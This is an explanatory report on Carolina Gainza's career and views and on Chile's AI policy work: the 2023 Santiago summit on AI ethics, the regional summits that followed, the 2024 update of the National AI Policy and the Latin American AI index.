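# Carolina Gainza and Chile's AI policy: the Santiago summit, the 2024 policy update and the AI bill

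## Carolina Gainza's career and her views on AI

Carolina Gainza Cortés (born 1978) is a Chilean sociologist and a scholar of digital literature, fiction and poetry that exist only as running software. She was Chile's Undersecretary of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation from 11 March 2022 to 6 November 2024, under President Gabriel Boric. During her term, the Ministry of Science hosted a regional summit on AI ethics in Santiago, updated the country's ten-year National AI Policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI systems. In January 2025 she returned to Universidad Diego Portales, the private university in Santiago where she had taught before entering government.

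It is hard to establish how much of the AI work was Gainza's, partly because she was an undersecretary, the second-ranking official of a Chilean ministry. The president appoints undersecretaries, who run the ministry's internal administration, coordinate the agencies under it and stand in for the minister when needed. The minister normally presents policy to the public. Gainza served under three ministers: Flavio Salazar from March 2022, Silvia Díaz from September 2022, and Aisén Etcheverry from March 2023, who was still minister when Gainza left. The summit, the policy update and the bill all date from Etcheverry's time as minister. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Inteligencia Artificial ya detecta redes delictuales, faltas de tránsito y pacientes prioritarios* (2024) called Etcheverry the minister in charge of the government's AI strategy.

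A literature scholar could end up in this job because the ministry covers more than science and technology. Its undersecretariat dates only from October 2019, and the budget office, Dipres, describes its mission as sustainable development in economic, sociocultural and human terms, with "knowledge" listed beside science and technology. Gainza had spent some fifteen years researching how culture changes once it relies on code, but she had no background in building AI systems.

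### Authorship and ownership in digital literature

Gainza studied sociology and Latin American studies at the University of Chile and then took a doctorate in Hispanic languages and literatures at the University of Pittsburgh. She defended her dissertation, *Escrituras Electrónicas en América Latina*, in December 2012, though the university's repository dates it 2013. Her 2018 book on digital narrative and poetry in Latin America has the same subtitle, "literary production in informational capitalism".

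In informational capitalism, firms make their money chiefly by producing, processing and owning information. Copying information costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so a firm that wants to charge for it has to keep it scarce through copyright, licences or technical locks. Digital writers work in this economy and use its materials, language and code. Gainza asks whether they reproduce its rules or get around them.

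Gainza defines digital literature narrowly. In *Interview with Carolina Gainza* (Prado Cardoso and Anzini, 2022), she excludes e-books and PDFs because they only move a printed page onto a screen. She says digital literature needs code to exist, and the reader has to do something, for example click, choose or type, before there is a text to read.

Gainza set out the consequences for authorship in *Networks of Collaboration and Creation in Latin American Digital Literature* (2017). A digital work usually needs writers, programmers, designers and musicians, so no one person can take the credit. She thinks the same was true of print to some extent, and that copyright privatised what many people had made together by attaching each work to one author. Digital networks make the joint labour visible again.

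One of her examples is *La Huella de Cosmos*, an online novel that the Peruvian-Venezuelan writer Doménico Chiappe directed between June and December 2005, sponsored by an arts school in Madrid. Chiappe proposed plots in a forum, where readers discussed them, suggested changes and developed the story. He then edited the results into a coherent text. Gainza compares this process to open software, where a programmer posts a program and other people propose modifications. The finished novel has nine chapters. In it, a philosopher named Aitor creates a fictional character, Cosmos, and brings him into the real world so that Aitor can enter cyberspace. Aitor falls into a coma. His friends blame Cosmos and look for him, but he is hard to find because he takes whatever form the people thinking about him desire.

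Gainza argues that the readers of this novel are also its authors, which also complicates its ownership. Even if a digital text has a copyright notice, anyone with the skill can copy it, alter it or continue the story on another site. She reads the character Cosmos, who has escaped his creator and become a threat, as a metaphor for online sharing and rewriting and the problems they cause for intellectual property.

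The fate of *La Huella de Cosmos* complicates her case, though. Chiappe remained the editor throughout, and he and the sponsor decided when the story would end. The novel has been offline since 2015, so even readers with the right to rewrite it have no text to work on, though its code may survive on somebody's computer. Copyright had little to do with this. Control of the platform mattered more, and an argument about collective authorship does not address it.

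Gainza calls disappearance the most threatening fact about digital production. In response, she and Carolina Zúñiga, a colleague at Diego Portales, developed the Cartography of Latin American Digital Literature, an online catalogue published in 2021. She explains in a later article on language models, *Modos de existencia y formas de creatividad posthumana* (2025), that the catalogue was meant to map the region's digital literature and to preserve works that would otherwise be lost as software is constantly replaced.

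Gainza had discussed AI in print before she took up AI policy, as part of what she calls the "digital condition". By this she means a new kind of human subjectivity in which human language and computer language intertwine, and she told Prado Cardoso and Anzini in an interview that literature made with AI shows it most clearly. In the same interview, she complained that easy-to-use writing software hides its code, so that "we do not know what is going on behind our screen". Asked about disinformation, she accepted that social networks need more regulation but said the rules must leave intact "the free circulation of knowledge, information, and culture". She also doubted that regulation would achieve much without public education in digital culture.

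### What she said in office

Gainza's best-documented personal involvement in AI work is an expert meeting in April 2023. A month after taking office, Etcheverry brought back the specialists who had advised on the 2021 policy and added new ones, partly in response to ChatGPT. Gainza co-led the discussion, according to a ministry release that the news site Mediabanco carried. The group covered automation and jobs, the blurring of true and false, cybersecurity, Chile's place in international standard-setting, and whether to regulate through general principles or more specific laws. Gainza reported a consensus in favour of a national strategy built on rights, equality, inclusion and participation in decisions. Etcheverry, who had helped write the 2021 policy, said that in under three years the focus had shifted from developing the technology to its social implications, which are much closer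 to Gainza's own field.

She spoke in more detail in August 2023, at a seminar on AI ethics at the University of Chile. The Center for Mathematical Modeling's *Undersecretary of Science warns of "advances and dangers" of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that she named biometric technologies, facial recognition systems and the use of private data as sources of danger. She then asked, "What kind of society do we want to build?" She answered that technology must not reproduce existing inequalities or create new ones, and that AI should be responsible, transparent, diverse and free of discrimination. She wanted human rights, environmental sustainability and people's welfare to guide it.

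She also spoke about Latin America's place in the debate. "It is very important that our region has a voice", she said, in a global discussion that was deciding where societies were heading. She announced the October summit and said Chile would present an updated AI policy there, with a stronger focus on ethics, regulation, and social, economic and cultural questions.

Other speakers that day were more specific. Felipe Tobar, who coordinated the centre's data science area, pointed out that ethically doubtful uses of AI were legal in Chile because no rule prohibited them, and urged decision makers to legislate. Amanda Cercas, a researcher at Bocconi University in Italy, warned that people trust chatbots too much when they seem human, a danger Gainza did not mention. Gainza herself gave facial recognition as an example, but she proposed neither a ban nor a particular safeguard, according to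 the account of the seminar.

Much of Gainza's vocabulary in her seminar speech matches UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding standard that the organization's member states adopted in 2021. The Recommendation asks governments to protect human rights, privacy, diversity and the environment wherever people build or use AI, and to keep humans responsible for what the systems do. The Ministry of Science (MinCiencia) describes Chilean policy as aligned with it. The speech is therefore good evidence of what Gainza was willing to defend in public, but weaker evidence that she held a position distinct from the ministry's.

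Her own programme in government was Conocimientos 2030 ("Knowledge 2030"), a research funding competition for university faculties of humanities, arts and social sciences. She led its development and discussed it with Jorge Palacios in *Carolina Gainza, subsecretaria de Ciencia*, a December 2023 interview about the programme for the magazine The Clinic. She complained that people had traditionally reduced the development of society to economic growth. The competition's official rules, *Bases Conocimientos 2030 Etapa2*, are based on a similar argument, that putting more science and technology into production is not enough and that Chile also needs its own concepts and theories to understand its territories.

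ANID, the state research agency, ran the competition, its first fund designed specifically for these fields. It chose 13 projects involving 17 universities, according to a University of Talca item published by Mediabanco. Talca's own project, with the University of O'Higgins, covers teaching, research and university governance, along with gender equity, cultural heritage and mental health. The fund is loosely connected with AI, which was one of several issues Gainza mentioned when she argued that these long-overlooked disciplines had become essential for dealing with climate change, security, migration and "technological advances such as AI".

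Diario Chañarcillo (2024), a newspaper in the northern region of Atacama, interviewed Gainza and named her main concerns as the gender gap in research, the role of the humanities and social sciences in public policy, working conditions for researchers, and a planned public institute on social coexistence. She described Conocimientos 2030 as a ten-year effort and called the social sciences key to future projects such as AI. The interview appeared on 8 May 2024, one day after the government introduced its AI bill, and she did not bring up the bill.

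### Language models and the question of control

Gainza gave her most developed account of AI after she left government, in the 2025 article, published that December in the journal *Anales de Literatura Chilena*. She opens by arguing that companies, international bodies, governments and scholars each define AI to suit their purposes, and that anyone who claims a stable definition is imposing one. She lists bills and national strategies among the documents that do this. This position is awkward for a former undersecretary whose ministry had sent Congress an AI bill, since a statute has to specify what it applies to. She prefers to treat AI as a sociotechnical system, in which hardware, code, power relations and political aims are intertwined.

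She develops this idea through two pieces by the Argentine writer Milton Läufer. In *Do Bots Worry About Writer's Block?* (2016), the user types a word, the program searches the web for it and prints what it finds, and the last word printed becomes the next search. The program can keep producing text indefinitely, so there is never a blank page, but the text doesn't form a story. Gainza draws on the American literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, who distinguishes cognition, a process that interprets information and chooses among options, from thinking, which requires consciousness. By that standard, both Läufer's bot and a modern language model can perform cognition without thinking.

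In the second piece, *In the Beginning Was the Prompt* (2024), the user enters a sentence and a language model generates text that might have come before it. Gainza entered a line by the poet Alejandra Pizarnik about a cage that has become a bird. The program produced a series of questions and answers about freedom and its limits, leading up to Pizarnik's line. Gainza concludes that every text is a response to earlier texts. A language model's output draws on an enormous amount of writing, much of it by people and some of it now by AI systems. She also credits these models with abilities that Läufer's 2016 bot lacked, such as learning patterns, connecting ideas and making sense of the information they supply. This extends her 2017 argument about collective authorship to include language models.

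Her view of who holds power over AI has changed more. In 2022 she said that whether a technology does good or harm depends on how people use it. In 2025 she wrote that AI is far from a neutral tool, and that when people treat it as one, the large technology companies that build and run it generally decide its course for everyone else. She added that the models learn mostly from material produced in the global North, mainly in English, and she sees Latin American digital literature as a place to try out alternatives. She still worries about inequality, as in the 2023 speech, but now connects it to companies and training data.

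The article does not discuss copyright or payment for training text, although Gainza had for years defended free copying against the publishing and music industries. AI companies also copy freely from the same open internet, at vast scale. Given her earlier work, she more or less has to address whether these companies are continuing the culture she championed or becoming a new set of private owners.

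She comes close to discussing AI escaping human control in two passages. Near the beginning, she says the centuries-old fantasy of building automata has been accompanied by the fear that a machine might surpass its makers and turn on them, "like Frankenstein". She links such stories to a habit of treating humans and technology as separate, which she rejects. Towards the end, she writes that humans still decide how much autonomy technical systems may have and adds, following Hayles, that those decisions are intertwined with the machines. The word "still" implies that this could change, but she does not say what should happen if it did. The distinction between knowing and thinking does not resolve this question, because a system could be highly capable without being conscious.

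Apart from those passages, Gainza has made no known public statement on loss of control or catastrophic risk from AI, either in office or since. This is only weak evidence of what she believes, because she was a deputy in a ministry whose minister did most of the talking about AI, and her academic subject is literature. The dangers she does discuss are surveillance through biometrics and facial recognition, misuse of private data, discrimination and inequality, and the power of a few companies over systems that the rest of the world depends on. When discussing this dependence, she quotes a passage in which Hayles imagines every computer failing at once, with cars that will not start, banks in chaos and the electrical grid down.

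## The 2023 Santiago summit on AI ethics and what followed

The forum that Gainza had announced at the August seminar took place in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023. Chile's Ministry of Science convened it with UNESCO and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. It included a conference at the foreign ministry, where people from companies, universities, parliament and civil society discussed AI ethics, and a summit of ministers and senior digital-policy officials, who met to agree on a joint declaration. According to a ministry release carried by Mediabanco (2023), the delegations set aside the afternoon of the 23rd for negotiations. They signed the declaration the next day at La Moneda, the presidential palace.

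Etcheverry wanted Latin America to speak with a common voice while the OECD, the United Nations and UNESCO were discussing how to govern AI. In remarks published in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023), she said the UN would present a proposal by December and that it would be historic for the region to arrive as a bloc. She said its countries had not worked together in this way on the internet or early machine learning, but were now doing so on AI.

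Reports disagree about how many governments took part. The ministry's opening-day release lists 18 countries as present. Two days later, InvestChile, the government's investment agency, listed 20 signatories in *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the same 18 plus Cuba and Ecuador. The two lists are consistent, and 20 is the number to use for signatures. Two other sources give higher attendance figures without naming the countries. The Ministry of Science's *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the report that the Boric government left for its successor, states that authorities from 24 countries attended. Inria Chile (2023), the Chilean centre of a French computing institute, put attendance at more than 30. Some governments may have attended without signing, but this is a guess.

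### The Santiago Declaration

The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) is four pages long, and most of it is preamble. The ministers accept that AI could make their economies more productive and inclusive, but warn that some uses put human rights at risk and cause fear and uncertainty about work, privacy and personal data, democracy, the running of government, and new inequalities. They add that AI without safeguards can reinforce discrimination and gender bias, and widen the gaps within and between countries. These are all social harms, and the declaration does not mention AI systems escaping human control, though the ministers concede that many scenarios are "still unthought of".

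In the most pointed passage, the ministers say they want Latin Americans to take part in AI research and development, and not only as "mere producers of raw data" or of manual annotations with little added value. Companies train AI systems on huge collections of text and images, and people label some of that material by hand, often for low pay. The ministers also call it urgent to bring the region's cultures into the AI built for it. Several later proclamations follow from these aims, including those on more representative training data, shared computing capacity and "endogenous solutions", meaning technology that the region develops itself.

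The ministers also complain that developing countries have been absent or poorly represented when governments and companies coordinate technology worldwide. They propose that the region coordinate its positions so that it can make its own decisions about AI.

The signatories agreed to start analysing the need for new legal frameworks, but not to adopt any. They also agreed to look for a balance between promoting innovation and *ex ante* regulation, which applies before a system has done any harm.

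The governments approved a working group "with a view to" an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean. They elected Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024, and each country agreed to name a contact person. They also said they would consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years.

The declaration is a promise by the governments that signed it, not a legally binding treaty. It has no ratification procedure, budget, penalties or deadline for countries to legislate. Some of the coverage made it sound firmer than it is. Radio Nuevo Mundo reported that humans must "always" keep oversight and the final decision, but the declaration lists human oversight among many principles that the ministers call a starting point for policy.

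### Gainza's part in the summit

Gainza's documented role was small. According to Inria Chile, she took part in a session on 24 October about Chile's experience of using AI. The social development minister, Javiera Toro, introduced it, and Gainza and the undersecretary of telecommunications "also participated". Inria Chile's account quotes several other speakers but not Gainza. The speakers at the opening ceremony were Etcheverry, the foreign minister Alberto van Klaveren, and the representatives of UNESCO and CAF. Etcheverry also led the negotiations between countries.

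Gainza's contact with UNESCO's work on AI predates Etcheverry's time as minister. In December 2022, while serving under Silvia Díaz, she attended UNESCO's first global forum on AI ethics in Prague, where governments discussed how to put the Recommendation into practice. Inria Chile's report on the forum (2023) lists her among the authorities there. Nothing on record indicates that she brought the idea of a regional forum back from Prague. Her only documented step in preparing the Santiago meeting is the August announcement. The signatories thanked Chile's ministries of Science and Foreign Affairs, but no individuals.

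She has no documented role in the working group either. Etcheverry represented Chile at UNESCO's next global forum, held in Slovenia in February 2024, as le Priol (2024) reported for La Croix International.

The passages of the declaration that sound most like Gainza have other documented origins. At the August seminar she had warned about inequality, wanted cultural questions in the new policy and insisted that the region have a voice. The drafters recorded in footnotes where much of their wording came from. They took the passage on culture and raw data from a statement on AI in Latin America issued in Montevideo in March 2023 (not the governments' Montevideo declaration of 2024). They credited the lines on discrimination and inequality to a resolution of the UN Human Rights Council and the UNESCO Recommendation, and the complaint about representation to a roadmap by the UN Secretary-General.

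The ministers also write, without a footnote, that states should think about "the society we want to build". This is closer to Gainza's August speech, in which she asked her audience what kind of society they wanted to build. The similarity is only suggestive, because the phrase is common and her speech may itself have used the ministry's standard wording.

The declaration also differs from Gainza's own views. In the declaration, culture matters mostly because AI products ought to reflect it. Gainza made a broader claim at an education event in September 2024, described in UNESCO's *Summit on the future of education* (2024), where she said that AI presents social, cultural, political and economic challenges as well as technical ones. The ministers also call it fundamental to work with the private companies that develop AI, and say those companies share the duty to respect human rights. Gainza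 was much warier of the largest of these companies in her 2025 article.

### From Santiago to Santo Domingo

Chile led the working group for about a year, but there is little public record of its leadership. There is no known account of the meeting it was supposed to call by June 2024. A preparatory meeting held that March is easy to mistake for it, but that meeting was for a different AI group, described in CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). That group is part of the digital agenda of CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, and Chile's Ministry of Science also helped to coordinate it.

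Colombia then held a separate summit in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024. Seventeen countries signed its declaration, 14 of which had also signed in Santiago. The OECD's entry on the *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance* (2026) notes that this was not a formal UNESCO summit declaration, but the governments credited the Santiago process and looked ahead to a regional roadmap. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la Gobernanza* (2024), they went further than Santiago on one point, promising to share good practice on building advanced, general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese. They made less progress towards speaking as a bloc, agreeing only to promote a dialogue aimed at reaching coordinated positions, which Etcheverry had hoped to take to the UN eight months earlier. Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph thanking international organisations because some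 of those named do not represent every country in the region.

The second summit in the Santiago series met in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. The OECD's entry for the *Declaración de Santiago* lists 15 countries at the Montevideo summit, and 13 of them had signed in Santiago. Seven Santiago signatories are missing from the list, including Argentina and Venezuela. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the governments thanked Chile for its leadership, handed the working group to Uruguay and made the summit an annual event. They described the group as a space for permanent dialogue, with UNESCO and CAF as its technical secretariat, and stressed each country's power to set its own policies.

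Their main product was a roadmap for 2024–2025, the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética para América Latina* (2024). It covers five areas: rules and institutions for AI, skills and jobs, vulnerable groups, the environment and climate, and infrastructure.

The Montevideo declaration does not mention the intergovernmental council, which had been the stated purpose of the working group a year before.

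The third summit missed the annual schedule. The organisers had planned it for October 2025 in the Dominican Republic, but postponed it to the first quarter of 2026 to secure higher-level political participation, according to the Ministry of Science's handover report. It took place in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, with more than 20 countries. The governments approved a second roadmap, for 2026–2027, covering the same five areas, and gave themselves twelve months to carry it out. The OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) lists the planned outputs: a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI, a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation, an open online course on gender and AI, a regional standard for data infrastructure, and studies and workshops on infrastructure. The Dominican Republic took over the working group for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's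 *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

As of late 2026 there is no sign that the council exists. At Santo Domingo the governments made the working group their permanent coordination body, so it now does part of the job they had wanted a council to do. The OECD's summary of the declaration does not mention a council.

The Ibero-American community, which joins Latin American countries with those of the Iberian peninsula, is another forum besides the working group. On 3 November 2026 it launched its own AI alliance to promote responsible AI and the region's digital sovereignty. Argentina and Paraguay, which both signed in Santiago, dissociated themselves from the alliance, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Agreeing on a single Latin American position looks about as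 hard as it did in 2023.

### What the process has produced

Latam-GPT, a language model launched in February 2026, is the nearest thing to a test of the call for home-grown AI. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) led the work, with participants from 15 countries. The Chilean outlet TVR reported that the model has more than 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. According to the handover report, CENIA based it on Meta's Llama 3.3 and did the preliminary training on Amazon's cloud while a Chilean computing centre was still being fitted out. CAF contributed US$250,000. English took up more of the processing than Portuguese, and the 18 terabytes of data still had little coverage of Indigenous peoples and the arts. The region did far more than supply raw data, but it depended on American companies for the underlying model and the computers. The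 project grew out of a proposal that CENIA made in 2023, so it is weak evidence that the declaration achieved anything.

An obvious criticism of the declarations is that they change little. The Chilean government came close to conceding this in its handover report, when it urged its successors to match political declarations and roadmaps with concrete action. At Santo Domingo, the governments presented the second roadmap as a move from planning to implementation, which suggests that the first had been mostly planning. They credited the first roadmap with progress on "regional instruments", but the OECD's summary does not identify any that countries were already using.

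The new outputs are at least specific enough to check in mid-2027, though they may not be the right ones. Luciana Benotti, a language-model specialist at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net for *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information in generative models' output. A playbook cannot solve that, though it might help officials react faster. Benotti also wanted regional coordination on the exploitation of workers. Federico Lecumberry, who teaches machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, welcomed the disinformation group but pointed out that the word "sovereignty" is missing from the agreement. In Montevideo, the governments had described their roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty.

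The group has survived two changes of leadership, a change of government in Chile and a postponed summit, which counts in its favour. In the same article, Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work for Latin America, proposed a harder test: counting the countries that turn their commitments into public policy, rather than the documents. There are few such countries so far. In slides from late 2024, UNESCO (2025) reported that six countries had completed and presented its assessment of their readiness to apply the Recommendation, and that four more were about to, but an assessment is not yet a policy. On the first day of its summit, the Dominican Republic announced an ethics code for how public bodies develop, buy and use AI, which it would approve by decree within days, according to Fernández (2026), in *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética*. This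 is the kind of result Burbano wants to count, although the Dominican government might well have written a code without the regional process.

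## The 2024 update of Chile's National AI Policy

Chile already had an AI policy when it hosted the Santiago summit. President Sebastián Piñera asked the Ministry of Science for one after officials compared other countries' strategies in 2019 and found more than 30 AI projects planned or running in Chile's public services. Twelve experts helped draft it, and two academics who had led the writing of a Senate report on AI later joined them. In the decree approving the policy, the Ministry of Science's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the government counted more than 8,000 participants, although about 5,300 of them had attended online seminars. When the ministry published a draft, 209 people and organisations commented on it.

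The policy had three axes, which Gainza later summarised as enabling factors, development and ethics. The Boric government decided to revise it after only two years. According to the ministry's handover report, the 2021 text set out principles but gave public bodies nothing practical to apply. They had no common rules for buying or using AI, and nobody had measured how prepared they were. Then generative AI spread, bringing sexualised images of children, faked video and impersonation. The Boric government had some interest in finding its predecessor's policy inadequate, but Etcheverry, who had worked on that policy, also thought in 2023 that the debate had moved on.

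### From the expert meeting to the official gazette

Work on the update began with the April 2023 meeting that Gainza and Etcheverry led. The ministry's release, carried by Mediabanco, names ten specialists. Most were engineers, data scientists or heads of research centres, but the group included an economist, a member of a law faculty, and Kathya Araujo, who researches social ties and imbalances of power. They agreed that Chile should identify the technology's risks and act on them, although even experts found it hard to decipher. Etcheverry wanted to study the European, American and Chinese approaches before deciding what to regulate.

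In August, Gainza told the seminar at the Center for Mathematical Modeling that Chile would present the updated policy at the October forum, but the presentation was delayed. According to the chronology in the Ministry of Science's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), the decree approving the update, experts were still reviewing the document in 2023 and a preliminary version appeared only in 2024. The ministry has not explained the delay, but the extra months let the drafters use the results of the summit and the recommendations of a Senate working group on AI law.

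The ministry ran an online consultation from January to March 2024, limited to the third axis, and 640 people took part. Between 78.3% and 91.7% of them agreed or strongly agreed with the proposals, depending on the item, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024). The percentages are weak evidence of what Chileans in general thought, because the participants were people interested enough to answer a government questionnaire. Claudia López, a computer scientist and associate researcher at CENIA, thought that new topics such as culture and digital violence reflected what people had asked for in the consultations.

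Boric and Etcheverry signed the decree, dated 11 April 2024. Etcheverry presented the policy at La Moneda in May, with UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, and the ministers of foreign affairs, culture and agriculture. Radio Nuevo Mundo does not list Gainza among those present.

The official gazette did not publish the decree until 28 January 2025, almost three months after Gainza had left, and her successor, Cristian Cuevas, certified the copy. No official explanation for the delay is known. The Comptroller General had to check the decree's legality, which may account for some of the time. The new decree repealed the 2021 one, so the old policy presumably stayed formally in force until that January, while ministries were already working from the new policy.

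### UNESCO's readiness assessment

Two assessments informed the update. The first was UNESCO's readiness assessment, which Chile carried out with help from CENIA between June and September 2023. It uses statistics and qualitative evidence about a country's institutions, rules, data, education and infrastructure to judge how well the country could put the UNESCO Recommendation into practice. The ministry organised six working groups in different parts of the country and one online, with more than 300 people from government, universities, industry and civil society. UNESCO published the result that October, and Chile became the first Latin American country to complete the process.

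Chile already did well in international rankings, but the ministry wanted this exercise because it could not tell from rankings whether public bodies could use AI safely. In the handover report, the ministry describes the problem as separating perceptions of leadership from actual capacity.

The findings quoted in the decree are mostly about connectivity, where Chile is strong. The country had 133 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, 3G coverage or better for 98% of the population, average download speeds of about 229 megabits per second and 15 data centres. The weaknesses were a shortage of people with the right skills and a gap between cities and the countryside.

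Azoulay summarised the recommendations at the launch. UNESCO wanted Chile to protect personal data and strengthen its existing laws, involve a wider range of people, especially women, in designing algorithms, and invest in cybersecurity and fast internet for everyone. She called Chile a world reference because it had accepted this advice. That praise was generous, since accepting the recommendations is easier than carrying them out. Chile promulgated a new personal data law in 2024, but progress on the other recommendations is harder to trace.

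Gainza has no documented role in the assessment, although it was under way when she spoke at the August seminar.

### The Latin American AI index

The second assessment is a ranking, the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which CENIA first published in 2023 and now produces with CEPAL (ECLAC in English). According to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025), the 2025 edition scored 19 countries on more than 100 sub-indicators in three dimensions: enabling factors; research, development and adoption; and governance.

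CEPAL's *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (2026) describes a methodological annex that explains how the compilers turn raw data into one score. They normalise the data, putting unlike things such as internet speeds and numbers of publications on a common scale. They also estimate missing values and assign weights that determine how much each indicator counts. Reasonable people could make any of these choices differently and get a somewhat different ranking.

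Chile has come first in all four editions of the index. In 2026 it scored 71.4, ahead of Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67, as TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reported. Colombia was fourth with 56.8. A country's scores are hard to compare from year to year because the index keeps changing. The second edition covered more countries and began to measure the use of AI as well as the conditions for it, the third examined adoption and skills in more detail, and the fourth added a twentieth country and the affordability of paid AI tools.

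The drafters of the 2024 policy used the first edition, including the unflattering parts:

- Chile had the fastest internet in Latin America but no sovereign high-performance computing for AI, meaning powerful computers under its own control.
- It had plenty of available data, but people made little use of them.
- Schools taught digital literacy, but not AI specifically.
- Chileans produced few patents and little open-source code.

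There are grounds for distrusting the index, which a Chilean centre, CENIA, produces and Chile always tops. Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, attended the April 2023 expert meeting and is the first-named coordinator of the 2025 index, Soto, Durán and colleagues' *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (2026). Antonia Moreno is both the index's executive secretary and CENIA's head of public advocacy, according to Cooperativa's *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026). The decree's reasoning is also somewhat circular, because its drafters list the creation of CENIA among the steps that put Chile at the top of CENIA's own index. The index's three dimensions have nearly the same names as the policy's three axes, so a country that organises its AI work as Chile does may find it easier to score well. That resemblance could have an innocent explanation, since the drafters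 chose the axes after comparing many countries' strategies.

CEPAL's involvement offers some reassurance, but less than the UN name suggests. A disclaimer in the 2025 methods volume states that it was not editorially reviewed and that its opinions are the authors' own. The published method is more reassuring, because outsiders can use it to challenge the result. CENIA has also published unfavourable findings about Chile. *Chile lidera índice regional de IA, pese a bajo gasto en I+D*, an undated item on the ILIA index's own site, puts the country below the regional average for patents and for women in AI research.

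The 2021 policy cites a 2020 index by the British firm Oxford Insights that ranked Chile 47th in the world and second in Latin America, behind Uruguay. So Chile's place near the top in the region looks solid, but its first place is less certain, because different weights might erase its three-point lead over Brazil. Brazil has about 92% of the region's AI computing capacity, and an index that gave more weight to hardware could well put it ahead.

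### Principles and axes

The policy's stated aim is to encourage the ethical and responsible development and use of AI, so that AI supports a new growth model for Chile. Like the first version, it runs to 2031. It defines AI systems inconsistently. The introduction uses the OECD's 2024 definition, which covers systems with implicit as well as explicit objectives, while the glossary keeps an older one limited to objectives that humans define.

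Three principles apply throughout the policy: AI should be ethical, responsible and centred on people; it should serve sustainable development; and Chile should work on it with other countries and with every part of society. The first principle has seven guidelines, on human control, robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Under the guideline on human control, people must be able to control and supervise AI systems adequately. The policy does not address the danger of AI escaping human control more directly than this, and it contains no specific measure for testing whether people could control an advanced system.

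The first axis, enabling factors, covers skills, infrastructure and data. The policy calls for AI to be taught in schools, technical institutes and universities, and for more high-performance computing, funded by both public and private investment. The second axis covers research and adoption. Although the index places Chile above the regional average, the policy describes AI adoption as low in both companies and government, and adds that few reliable data exist. At the launch, Etcheverry nevertheless said that 24% of microenterprises, 30% of small and medium-sized firms and 35% of large ones were incorporating AI. The policy also aims to bring Chilean research on AI up to the OECD average. A footnote gives 2.74 for the OECD and 0.33 for Chile in 2020 without naming a unit, but these look like total research spending as a percentage of GDP. If so, Chile's spending was about an eighth of the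 OECD average.

Most of the revisions were to the third axis, governance and ethics, which now has ten topics. Radio Nuevo Mundo identifies five of them as new.

| Topic in the third axis | New in 2024 | One of the proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and institutions | | Put ethics and transparency requirements into public purchasing |
| International coordination | Yes | Work with Latin American and Caribbean countries on AI governance |
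| Environment and climate crisis | Yes | Evaluate and prevent environmental damage from AI infrastructure |
| Gender equality | | Monitor women's participation in research |
| Inclusion and non-discrimination | Yes | Promote tools that test AI systems for bias |
| Effects on work | | Study how labour law should protect workers from technological change |
| Children and adolescents | Yes | Develop recommendations and rules to protect children's data and well-being |
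| Creation and intellectual property | | Take part in international talks on AI and intellectual property |
| Culture and heritage | Yes | Promote open databases and research projects on heritage |
| Secure digital ecosystem | | Include AI in cybersecurity and cyberdefence strategies |

This is broadly the change that Gainza had announced in August 2023, but no document shows that she wrote any of it.

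The policy's passages on culture don't much resemble Gainza's work, though that is where one would most expect to find her influence. The policy focuses mainly on using AI to preserve heritage, such as decaying historic sites, museum collections and oral traditions. It doesn't mention works that exist only as software, the kind that Gainza's catalogue was meant to save. Its discussion of intellectual property is closer to her subject. It considers whether a machine can own rights and whether the law should protect what machines make, and it aims to balance authors' rights against innovation and fair access to information. It leaves all of this open, including whether companies should pay for the texts they use to train models.

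The policy diagnoses the gender problem well, but its remedies are weaker. The drafters explain that some facial recognition systems make far more errors on women's faces, particularly those of women of African descent, because white men dominate the training data. But the actions listed under gender cover women's participation in research and industry and their exposure to automation, not training data. The action on testing for bias is listed under inclusion and applies to all groups. Gainza had named facial recognition as a danger in itself, but the policy mainly treats it as a technology that works badly for some people.

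The updated policy describes inequality as unequal access between urban and rural areas, generations, ethnic groups, and people with and without disabilities. It notes that the global North has dominated the debate on AI principles and much of the technology. It does not mention the market power of the largest AI companies, which Gainza stressed in 2025.

The policy's section on the environment covers the energy that AI consumes and Chile's advantages in solar and wind power, but omits the water that data centres use for cooling. Residents and environmental groups raised water use within weeks, at government meetings in May 2024 on a separate plan for data centres.

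### The action plan and its results

The policy contains few numbers and no deadlines for individual measures. It leaves those to an action plan. The decree describes this plan as still to be written, although Etcheverry had presented it eight months before the gazette published the decree.

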